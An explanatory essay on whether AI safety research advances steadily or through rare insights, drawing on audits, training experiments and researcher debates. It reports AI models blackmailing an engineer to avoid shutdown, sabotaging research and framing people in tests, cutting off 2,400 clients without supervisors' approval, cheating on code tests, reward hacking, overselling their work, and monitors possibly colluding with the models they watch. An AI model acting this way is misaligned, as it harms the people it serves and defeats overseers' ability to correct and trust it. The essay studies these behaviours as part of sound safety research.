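# Does AI safety research advance steadily or in rare jumps, and can its progress be forecast?

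## What steady progress and rare jumps mean

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and to show whether they do. It includes alignment (shaping a system's behavior and goals), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Researchers disagree about how this work advances. Some see steady improvement that grows with effort. Others expect long waits for a few decisive insights. Still others think nobody can tell how close a solution is.

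The disagreement matters to any developer or government that expects much more capable AI by some date, because it needs to know whether safety methods will be ready by then. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, whatever their aims. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish safety research by its purpose, which is to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Making a model better at finding flaws in software increases its capabilities, while testing whether it would exploit those flaws without permission is safety research. Some changes do both, since a model that follows instructions more closely is safer and also more useful. Bengio and colleagues think capabilities are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks.

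Developers already plan around dates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pairs a forecast with safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. It finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of the January 2027 target. It moved the target for two experimental security projects from May to September 2026, and then broadly completed them. In October 2026 it retired its alignment goal, much of which it had carried out, to think longer about which goals help alignment most. Three goals are too few to establish a pattern. Still, it is much harder to set a date for answering a question that researchers are still trying to formulate than for finishing a tool whose parts engineers know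 how to build.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which training waits for safety evidence. In August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any such run on the most advanced models continue only with structured safety documentation.

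How long a hold of this kind lasts depends on how safety research advances. The company can estimate when the hold will end if evidence builds up at a steady rate, but not if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet. In that case, the temptation to go ahead without the idea grows. A planner therefore has to consider the pattern of progress as well as its average speed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

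### Value, timing and total

People who argue about whether progress is steady or sudden often confuse three things that don't always go together: how much discoveries differ in value, how irregularly they arrive, and how smooth the total looks once there are many of them.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Book sales are heavy-tailed because one bestseller can outsell the rest of a publisher's list, whereas heights are not, because even a very tall person adds little to the combined height of a hundred people. If the value of safety discoveries is distributed like book sales, the number of published papers is a poor measure of the field's progress.

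The timing of advances can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler that has never failed is more likely to fail this winter than it was in its first winter, so its hazard rate rises with age. A process is memoryless when its hazard rate does not depend on how long one has already waited. Rolling a die for a six is memoryless because the chance is one in six on every roll, even after twenty failures. A long dry spell in research is a reason to expect an advance soon if the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for the boiler, but not if research is memoryless.

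Unequal value and irregular timing can occur separately. A weekly lottery pays out on a fixed schedule, but its prizes are very unequal. Raindrops land at random times but are similar in size, and the water in a rain gauge still rises smoothly because each drop adds so little.

A calculation shows when adding up has this smoothing effect. Imagine two research programmes that each produce, on average, 100 units of safety progress in ten years. In the small-steps programme, advances worth one unit each arrive at random, about ten a year. In the one-leap programme, advances worth one unit arrive at random at about five a year, and a single big advance worth 50 units comes at some point in the ten years, with every moment equally likely. Halfway through, they compare like this:

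| After five years | Small steps | One leap |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress | 50 units | 50 units |
| Usual range | 43 to 57 units | 20 to 30, or 70 to 80 units |
| Chance of at least 40 units | over 90% | about 50% |
| Chance of at least 70 units | under 1% | about 43% |

Both programmes average 50 units, but in the one-leap programme that average is almost useless as a forecast because progress is hardly ever near it. Small steps are much better for someone who needs 40 units by year five, while someone who needs 70 has almost no chance without the leap. Whether jumpy progress is worse therefore depends on how much safety is needed.

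Each advance in the small-steps programme is as unpredictable as rolling a six, but the total is easy to forecast. With N equal advances that arrive at random, the total typically differs from its average by about the square root of N. For 100 advances that is 10 units, or 10% of the total, and for 10,000 advances it is 100 units, or 1%. The total becomes hard to forecast when one advance makes up a large share of it, as happens in a heavy-tailed field.

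Whether progress looks steady or jumpy also depends on the period considered. A mechanical engineer illustrated this with robotics in a comment on John Wentworth's essay on research strategy, *So you want to make marginal progress*. Over any five years, the engineer suggests, one or a few large bottlenecks often hold robotics back: machine vision and batteries now, perhaps motor power ten or fifteen years ago. Over many decades, the breakthroughs that remove these bottlenecks may look like small steps in gradual progress. The shorter period matters more to anyone with a deadline a few years away.

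### When an advance counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance, on some measure, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A household that saves $2,000 a year and then inherits $200,000 gains the equivalent of a hundred years of saving in one day. The research group AI Impacts used this idea to study the history of technology, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a technology that had been gaining two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities as moderate from ten years and large from a hundred.

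AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the years that passed are subtracted. The sudden advance only brings the technology back to its trend. A planner could therefore wait decades for progress in a field that has no discontinuities.

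The size of a jump also depends on the curve one expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven moderate discontinuities when compared with a straight or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

### Progress on what?

Whether progress looks steady or jumps can depend on how it is measured, and there is usually more than one possible measure. For cotton gins, the machines that take seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists eight, from the amount a machine can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of workers it injures. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

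Safety research has the same difficulty in a worse form, because a test score can improve without the underlying problem being solved. *Alignment is not solved*, by a researcher at Anthropic, discusses agentic misalignment, which is harmful conduct by a model acting on its own to carry out a task. Anthropic added some training examples and rewards aimed at this conduct, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. The problem is solved by that measure, but the researcher describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. That will change once models are too capable for people to follow much of what they do.

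Partial solutions to some problems don't count. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post of advice to alignment researchers, describes a hypothetical research agenda that needs solutions to A, B and C. If a team solves A and B but fails at C, the whole agenda fails, and much of the effort on A and B may be wasted. A commenter on the post contrasts this with earning money, where partial success still pays.

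A bridge has all-or-nothing value. Builders may add ten metres a week for two years, so its length is easy to forecast, but traffic stays at zero until the last week and then jumps. Bridge builders know how wide the river is, whereas people disagree about how much safety research is needed, so we can't forecast when it will be enough from a steady rate of progress alone.

### The three views and where they part

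On the steady view, models become better aligned as they become more capable, and researchers can strengthen that trend with repeated experiments and more computing power. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) defends a version of this view. It argues that alignment is not one clever idea away from being solved, but also that the gains so far fall short of what the rising stakes require.

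On the decisive-insight view, safety research has a hard central problem, and small improvements will mostly not carry over to its solution. Wentworth argues for this view and expects at least one paradigm shift, a change in the field's basic approach, before AI far surpasses people.

On the view that progress is unpredictable, researchers cannot tell whether they are one year from a solution or thirty, because the work feels much the same in both cases. Neither a rising trend nor a long period without breakthroughs would then help much in predicting when the solution will come.

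A person can hold parts of more than one of these views. Someone may believe that a few insights will account for most of the value and also that nobody can predict when they will come. Barak is optimistic about the direction of the trend but not about whether it is steep enough.

Researchers disagree about whether safety has a central problem. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Wentworth, says that most work in fields such as medicine and computer chess makes small parts slightly better, and he doubts that safety must be different. Wentworth answers that when only small improvements remain in a field, someone has already solved its big problem. They also disagree about whether people will need a new paradigm before they can safely hand the research over to AI.

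Another question is what small improvements contribute to large ones. *Historical investigation on the relation between incremental improvements and paradigm shifts*, a proposal for a research project, sets out five possibilities:

- Small improvements have almost no effect on when a paradigm shift comes.
- They draw attention and money to the field, and some of that money reaches the people who are attempting something bigger.
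- They keep cautious funders paying through years that would otherwise have nothing to show.
- Most paradigm shifts begin as attempts at a small improvement that happen to uncover something deeper.
- Small improvements lay foundations, and no shift can come before those are in place, however hard people look for it.

What to fund depends on the answer. If small improvements make no difference, money should go to long shots. If they lay the foundations, it makes sense to pick good measures and work on raising them, even for someone sure the decisive step will be a jump. The fourth possibility makes choosing hard for any funder, since nobody could tell in advance which modest project will matter.

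The remaining disputes concern forecasting. People disagree about whether a decisive advance becomes more likely in any given year as work accumulates, and how much adding human or AI researchers would raise that chance. They also disagree about whether good scores on today's tests are evidence about systems whose work people can no longer check. Those who trust the scores can extend the trend to forecast a date, but those who don't can't forecast this way even if every score improves on schedule.

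## The case that safety improves steadily with effort

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published in March 2026 by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is one of the clearest statements of the steady view. Barak calls the graphs fake because he drew them from intuition rather than data. One line shows capabilities rising exponentially. Another shows alignment rising with them, meaning that more capable models more reliably do what their developer's written rules intend.

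Barak doesn't expect one clever idea to be enough, so the task is to turn computing power into better alignment. That will take many rounds of experiments on honesty, following people's intent, monitoring and the behavior of large groups of AI agents. AI can help with those experiments, but Barak doesn't want to wait for AI to take over the problem, because companies will meanwhile keep giving it higher-stakes work, including AI research.

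Developers shaped early chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, so progress could have levelled off once models became too capable for people to judge. Barak thinks models have arguably passed the point where human supervision alone can keep them safe, yet their alignment is still improving, partly because one model can check another's work. This check would fail if models began scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), because the monitor could collude with the model it was meant to watch. Barak sees little scheming so far and calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety. Critics replied that people could still judge most of what models did in early 2026, so progress may not yet have reached the point where it would level off.

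Barak is less optimistic that the alignment line is steep enough. Models still say false things, give in to users who try to trick them, and reward hack, finding loopholes that earn the reward without doing the task. Barak has suggested that each time capability grows tenfold, the chance of an error may have to fall by some constant factor. If that factor is five and researchers manage only three, then after three tenfold increases in capability, errors would be 27 times rarer but would need to be 125 times rarer. The error rate would have fallen steadily, while the gap between it and the required rate would have grown to almost five times.

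Jan Leike, then leading Anthropic's alignment science team, came to a similar view. By early 2025, several of the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests for its code. Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which *Alignment is not solved* admits "didn't age well". Over the next six months, Anthropic's models improved markedly in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions work very well.

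Results haven't always grown with effort, though. Leike, one of the field's optimists, reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to grade, and made little progress. They don't really know why.

### An audit of five Claude models

In early 2026 a small research team measured how closely Claude models follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why. The team broke the document into 205 testable tenets, such as the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. For each tenet, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the auditor and tried to lead the model being tested into a violation in conversations of up to 30 turns. The model being tested could also use tools. An AI judge scored every conversation on 38 scales, and a second AI review checked which of the flagged conversations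 contained real violations. The second review rejected more than half of the flags for every Claude model, confirming 30 of 74 for Sonnet 4.

| Model, oldest first | Confirmed violations | Rate | Range that fits the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 11% to 21% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 | 7.3% | 4% to 12% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 | 4.4% | 2% to 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 | 2.9% | 1% to 6% |
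| Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 | 2.0% | 1% to 5% |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate behind each count. The intervals overlap a good deal, so some of the steps could be luck.

The fall from 30 violations in 200 conversations with Sonnet 4 to 4 in 205 with Sonnet 4.6 is very unlikely to be chance. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap that wide would turn up less than once in ten thousand audits. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 would turn up by chance about once in fifty audits, and so would the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The other differences between neighboring rows could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, are only three violations apart. The counts show that the rate fell substantially, and then fell again, but not that it fell smoothly. The team ran the audit only once, to save money, and a repeat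 could shift the numbers.

The largest fall in the violation rate came before Anthropic began its special training on the constitution. As far as the team could tell, that training started with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 didn't have it, but its violation rate was still half that of Sonnet 4. That drop accounts for 7.7 of the 13 points by which the rate fell overall. The team's best guess was that several training methods each help somewhat and that their effects add up. It couldn't tell how much of the later gain came from the special training and how much from a well-organized training process. This fits the steady view, since no single technique seems to account for most of the improvement.

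OpenAI's models show a similar pattern in tests of how well they follow the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The violation rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o, 5.1% for GPT-5, 3.9% for GPT-5.1 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting. Again, only the first drop is clearly larger than chance would explain, and part of it may be because OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o on the latest version of the rules. GPT-5 had ten violations and GPT-5.2 had seven. Setting GPT-5.2 to reason less raised its rate to 7.1%, a bigger change than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but the increase was from 7 violations to 14 and could also be due to chance.

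When tested against Claude's constitution, GPT-5.2 broke the rules in 15.0% of conversations, the same rate as Sonnet 4. Anthropic's low rates therefore mean that its models have become better at following Anthropic's document, which is a narrower achievement than behaving better by everyone's standards. That ability still matters, because a company that can't reliably give a model the character it has chosen has little hope of giving it a safe one.

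Some kinds of failure disappeared in the newer models. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both wrote attack code for industrial control systems when the auditor presented it as a training exercise or a contest, but neither 4.6 model did. Other failures remained, though, as in a scenario where Opus 4.6 was monitoring a company's infrastructure at night and mistook a routine backup for suspicious activity. When its supervisors didn't answer for three minutes, it cut off 2,400 clients. The team suspects that many of the remaining failures occur where the constitution gives competing instructions. If so, better training won't help until someone rewrites the constitution. A different search method also found many invented facts that the audit had missed, which is one of several reasons to treat such scores with caution.

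### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the work behind these gains. The work began with agentic misalignment. In the best-known test, a model acting on its own learns from a fictional company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

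The researchers first had to find out where the behavior came from. Their training might have accidentally rewarded it, or the model might have picked it up from the text it first learned language from, which includes plenty of science fiction about rogue machines. They concluded that the second explanation was mostly right, and that their safety training, nearly all of it ordinary chat, hadn't prepared the model for situations where it acts on its own and uses tools.

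They then tried to fill the gap, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the model's average rate of misconduct in three traps, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training data is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The model resists similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
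| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The second row surprised the researchers. Examples of a model doing the right thing in situations very much like the test barely helped, while explaining why the action was right helped a great deal. The advice data worked about as well as 28 times as much of the other kind, even though in those examples the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The most important step in preparing the advice data was having Claude check each answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit better. Without that step, misconduct was 19% instead of 1%.

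Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment. Models that were better aligned when reinforcement learning began stayed better aligned throughout. Adding descriptions of tools the model never needed sped up other safety training, apparently because it added variety.

Judged by the blackmail test alone, this history looks like a sudden jump, because the blackmail rate fell from as high as 96% in May 2025 to about zero with Sonnet 4.5 in September. But that first success came partly from training on imitations of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the advice data led to better results on a broader audit that didn't resemble that data. The work was ordinary engineering and required no new theory of how models think.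 Researchers found a fault, guessed the cause, tried several remedies and kept the ones that also helped elsewhere.

It does show that the steps can be very unequal, since one rewriting stage made the difference between 19% and 1%. This is compatible with steady progress if such finds are common and researchers can reach them by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, and that they did most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models.

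### Researchers who changed their minds

Some researchers have become much more hopeful. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used to put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Dalrymple lowered it to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

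Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn what people value from the enormous amount of human writing they train on, so developers don't have to teach it from nothing. More reinforcement learning was expected to make models pursue the wrong things, but they have mostly become better at doing what developers intend. The simplest remedies often work, too. When researchers rewarded a model for passing a lie detector that reads its internal activity, its rate of lying dropped from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso had expected the model to learn to fool the detector instead.

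The argument also assumes that developers can fail and try again. When a bridge falls, engineers learn from it and build the next one better. Garriga-Alonso thinks AI developers can do the same because models improve gradually and cost so much to build that no single new one will suddenly overpower everyone. Each aligned model can then help to align the next. If that is right, nobody needs to solve the whole problem in advance.

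Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, replied in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger agrees that current models are pretty well aligned, and has therefore lowered one estimate, the chance that training on human text alone produces a catastrophically misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%. But Hubinger had always considered that the least likely of three dangers. Hubinger most fears training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business, because gathering money and influence helps them succeed. Developers had done little of this training by then, so the models' good behavior is weak evidence about its effects.

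Chris Olah, another researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be: trivial, as hard as making steam engines work, as hard as the Apollo moon programme, as hard as the P versus NP problem in mathematics, or impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment is about as hard as steam engines if the task is only to train away bad behavior that people can easily detect, but sees little evidence against it being as hard as Apollo.

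*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates positions on this scale in person-years of work. Steam-engine safety took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, with 10,000 as a middle figure, and the paper's author guesses that the field is 10–20% done. Together, the middle figure and the guess imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than steam engines needed and far less than Apollo. These numbers are very rough. Language models produced most of them, and two of the models disagreed by a factor of two or more about the work done so far.

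The essay's account of how safety work gets done is more useful than its totals. It compares AI safety to aviation and nuclear power, where engineers add precautions, patch gaps and study failures until the result is safe enough. Its author expects AI safety to go the same way and worries less about catastrophe than five years ago, but still doesn't think the field will finish in time at its present rate of growth. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, agrees that safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will make the effort without regulation.

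These changes of mind add little independent evidence that progress is steady, because the researchers were mostly reacting to the same well-behaved models that the audits measured. Not everyone moved the same way, either. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) describes reaching that estimate from 3.38% in about a year, partly because smarter systems were still doing things that they admitted were wrong. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* considers Claude's niceness and ability to do some moral philosophy a poor argument for optimism. It is hopeful instead because the first AI systems to transform the economy may still be rather stupid in many ways, which would give people useful help before the dangerous abilities arrive.

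### What the steady view predicts

If safety improves steadily with effort, violation rates on a fixed test should keep falling from one generation of models to the next, without long standstills. Checking this will take bigger audits. Sonnet 4.6 had four violations in 205 conversations. A successor with half that rate would have about two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take around 2,300 conversations with each model.

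More effort should also produce more safety. The blackmail experiments hint at this, since nearly tripling the training data cut misconduct from about 3% to 1%, but two data points are too few to show a trend. Comparing developers would be a better test. Those that put a larger share of their computing power into alignment should improve faster. Anthropic calls its first results from AI agents that do alignment work "early positive signals", and it should see further gains as it runs more of these agents.

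The gains should appear where developers weren't looking for them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes Greenblatt's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often oversold their work, stopped early or cheated, much more than Greenblatt would have expected from Anthropic's own reports. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced by April 2027, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone by then.

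Greenblatt also thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check. Anyone who holds the steady view has to expect improvement there too, even if it is slower, because advanced AI will do more and more such work. Leike's colleagues got stuck on a closely related problem in 2025. If several more years of well-funded work on hard-to-check tasks bring no improvement while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, effort produces steady progress only on the easier part of the problem.

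## The case that safety waits on a few decisive insights

Effort may produce steady progress only on the easier part of the problem. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, thinks the harder part needs insights that nobody has had yet, and that these will make most of today's work useless. He argues this in an essay on marginal progress, using a story about seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles before online maps existed.

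Alice works on the main question of which highway to take for most of the trip. While she thinks, the others try to help. One plans a route between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, and another finds a gas station near the coast at the halfway point. A third works forwards from San Francisco, and a fourth works backwards from the hotel. Then Alice chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, so all four have wasted their time. The friend who bought snacks has helped, because people get hungry on any route. The seventh friend has helped too, by noticing that only a couple of easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles and working out the way to the hotel from both.

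Alice can ignore the gas station when she picks a highway, because she can easily find another one. Her friends, however, have to do work that fits her decision before they know what it will be. Wentworth concludes that a modest contribution to an unsolved field is usually worth nothing unless it would be useful under almost any solution.

Readers of the essay objected that researchers can act on probabilities, as someone who gives Interstate 5 a 65% chance of being the route can sensibly plan for it. Wentworth agreed, but said the difficult case is when nobody can even list the possible routes. Others thought a field could accept some wasted work. If twenty researchers each prepare for a different one of twenty equally likely routes, nineteen lose their work, but the field has what it needs when the answer comes. Wentworth replied that a lot of research is predictably useless and that researchers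 have an obvious motive to believe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that the mold that contaminated a petri dish and led to penicillin had not looked like a generally useful line of work beforehand.

The parable assumes that one choice settles everything else. A reader who admired the essay noted that it never really argues that AI safety works this way.

### Why researchers might drift towards easier problems

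Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. He thinks the main cause is selection. Suppose two newcomers each have a few months of funding. One tries to elicit a model's latent knowledge, which means getting it to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The first correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. The second has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this repeats for a few years, most of the field ends up working on problems that are easy to make progress on.

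On this account, companies also select among theories of safety, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will tend to adopt the theory most favorable to racing. Wentworth also thinks that people avoid hard problems. A researcher briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees nowhere to start, goes back to something easier, and comes up with reasons for doing so afterwards. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can find places to start when others can't.

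Companies' use of AI for research shows some sign of this selection. Anthropic tested its automated alignment researchers on problems with public benchmarks, and contrasted these with tasks like eliciting latent knowledge, which are hard to supervise. It had a good reason to choose problems with benchmarks, since a benchmark can catch errors that a person would miss, but the choice still directed the automated researchers' work to problems where success is easiest to measure.

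But Wentworth admits that selection would favor easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, and his essay assumes they aren't. His remedy also has a weakness. Physicists who see a place to start feel they are making progress, but so do newcomers with small results, and the physicists may be no better off. One critic pointed out that physicists can test most of their theories by experiment, and that where they can't, as in string theory, they still argue about whether beautiful mathematics amounts to progress.

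### What an insight might look like

Wentworth's own candidate is a theory of natural abstraction, the idea that the world makes some concepts more useful than others. In a box of gas, for example, molecules collide chaotically, so small uncertainties about their motion grow until almost all the detail is useless for prediction. Only a few quantities remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas with those quantities. If the same holds for more complicated things, people could learn to recognize concepts inside an AI very unlike themselves, choose a good one, and point the AI's planning at it.

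So far this has produced one main result, which Wentworth calls natural latents. A natural latent is information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts have in common. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and the search for the next one as "wide open". A commenter who had followed the earlier work doubted that natural latents were much progress, and suspected that concepts such as love and humor depend too much on how human minds are built for an AI to share them.

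*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports a conversation in which Wentworth guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one, an estimate that can't be converted into a date. He didn't count natural abstraction as one of the three, but thought it was likely to lead to a better paradigm.

### Soares and the hard bits

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, reached a similar view by asking what would make existing plans fail. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that the difficulty is more technical than moral, because people don't know how to aim a very capable AI at any goal, let alone which goal to choose.

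Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many tasks far from its training but its alignment does not. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to leave descendants, and for a long time their instincts served that end well enough. Then culture and technology made people vastly more capable, and they invented birth control, which let them follow the same instincts without having children.

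In 2022 Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would survive such a turn. One plan was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody could build an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamond, and that diamond is a much easier target than truth because it is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animal brains throughout evolution. The scans might decode vision very well, then fail when one species starts doing abstract mathematics.

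He thought interpretability was worth doing but that most of it was not ambitious enough. He approved of Wentworth's project because it attacked the right problem, although he didn't expect it to work. He considered the problem only normally hard and saw the danger as "death by problem not assailed". A hundred fairly independent attempts on it would have made him much more hopeful. He thought the theoretical work he liked best would take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

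Several of the researchers Soares criticized answered him. Rohin Shah agreed that his own plans didn't deal with a sharp left turn, and said this was because he thought one was unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Another commenter questioned the comparison with evolution, since people who build AI choose what it learns from. Human behavior has also changed less than the birth control example suggests, since people still make friends, tell stories and eat, as their ancestors did.

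Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, wrote the longest reply. His work on eliciting latent knowledge was among the work Soares had criticized. Christiano looks for the hardest difficulty he can state concretely and works on that. His team would write down an algorithm, look for a case where it fails, and try to repair it or show that no repair is possible. He had considered several ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as working out better ways to think. Some posed real problems, but he found none that clearly made his approach unworkable, and he asked Soares to describe one that did.

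Wentworth objected that stating the problem properly may itself be the hard part, in which case Christiano's method skips it. He said that when many different plans fail in ways that feel alike, researchers should work on what the failures have in common, even if they can't yet define it. Christiano accepted this in principle but answered that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so no pattern of failures yet points to a sharp left turn. He compared himself to a cryptographer who blocks a known way of intercepting messages while a skeptic complains that the real problem is that security is hard.

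Christiano has the stronger argument about method in this exchange, because researchers can't work on a difficulty that nobody can describe. But the lack of a description doesn't make the difficulty less likely to exist, and if it does exist, Christiano's method would find it only once someone could imagine a specific case.

### Research that nobody can hurry

Soares also makes an argument about time, using a deliberately simple model. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each need 25 years of serial time, meaning they take 25 calendar years however many people work on them. Four people could work on these in parallel, but they couldn't finish before year 25.

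If advanced AI is 26 years away, the field barely has enough time. If a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but also brings AI forward by two years, that leaves 24 years for the remaining work, which takes 25, and in the model everyone dies. Soares is arguing against researchers who defend work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment even more.

The result depends on how long the slowest work takes, not on the split between 900 and 100. The table varies the four serial pieces and assumes there are enough people for everything else.

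| The four serial pieces | Least time needed | Ready in 26 years? | Ready in 24 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years each, side by side | 25 years | Yes | No |
| 25 years each, one after another | 100 years | No | No |
| 2 years each, side by side | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
| 2 years each, one after another | 8 years | Yes | Yes |

A delay or speedup of two years changes the outcome only in the first row, where Soares sets the deadline one year after the work would finish. In the second row, the field would miss the deadline either way. In the third, the ordinary five-year pieces now take the longest.

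The trade that Soares condemns can even let the field succeed if the remaining pieces of work take two years each. Suppose AI is six years away and 100 researchers must first complete 900 person-years of work that comes in five-year pieces. Each has time to finish only one piece, so together they complete at most 500 person-years and fail. If someone did all 900 person-years for them but brought AI two years closer, they would have four years left for the two-year pieces.

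Soares defends the 25-year figure by pointing to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed someone to withdraw and rethink the basic concepts for years. He also says that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows them well enough to see past them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, 25 years is quick. Commenters objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. The reply was that engineers can't join in large numbers until someone knows what to build. That may be true of a full theory of alignment, but it is much less clear if practical know-how is enough to keep the next generation of AI safe, and that generation can then help with the one after.

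Even if its numbers are wrong, Soares's model shows how measuring progress by effort can mislead. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses from person-years that the field is 10–20% done. In Soares's model, researchers could finish 92% of the person-years in the first five years and still have 20 years to go. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions that depend on taste, such as which ideas to pursue, take up only a very small part of his team's alignment research time, so he expects big gains from automating just the engineering. But those decisions can still determine how long the research takes if they have to be made in order and each needs years of thought.

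### Whether researchers stack

Soares says researchers "stack" if four times as many of them finish in about a quarter of the time. He thinks the people able to lead alignment research don't stack, because each new leader has set off in a new direction. Christiano's programme did not help that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Wentworth's arrival sped up neither. Soares guesses that assistants and good support might make one leader twice as fast, but he tried several ways to get leaders to combine their efforts and failed. If every direction would take exactly 30 years to succeed, adding more directions would not produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one began.

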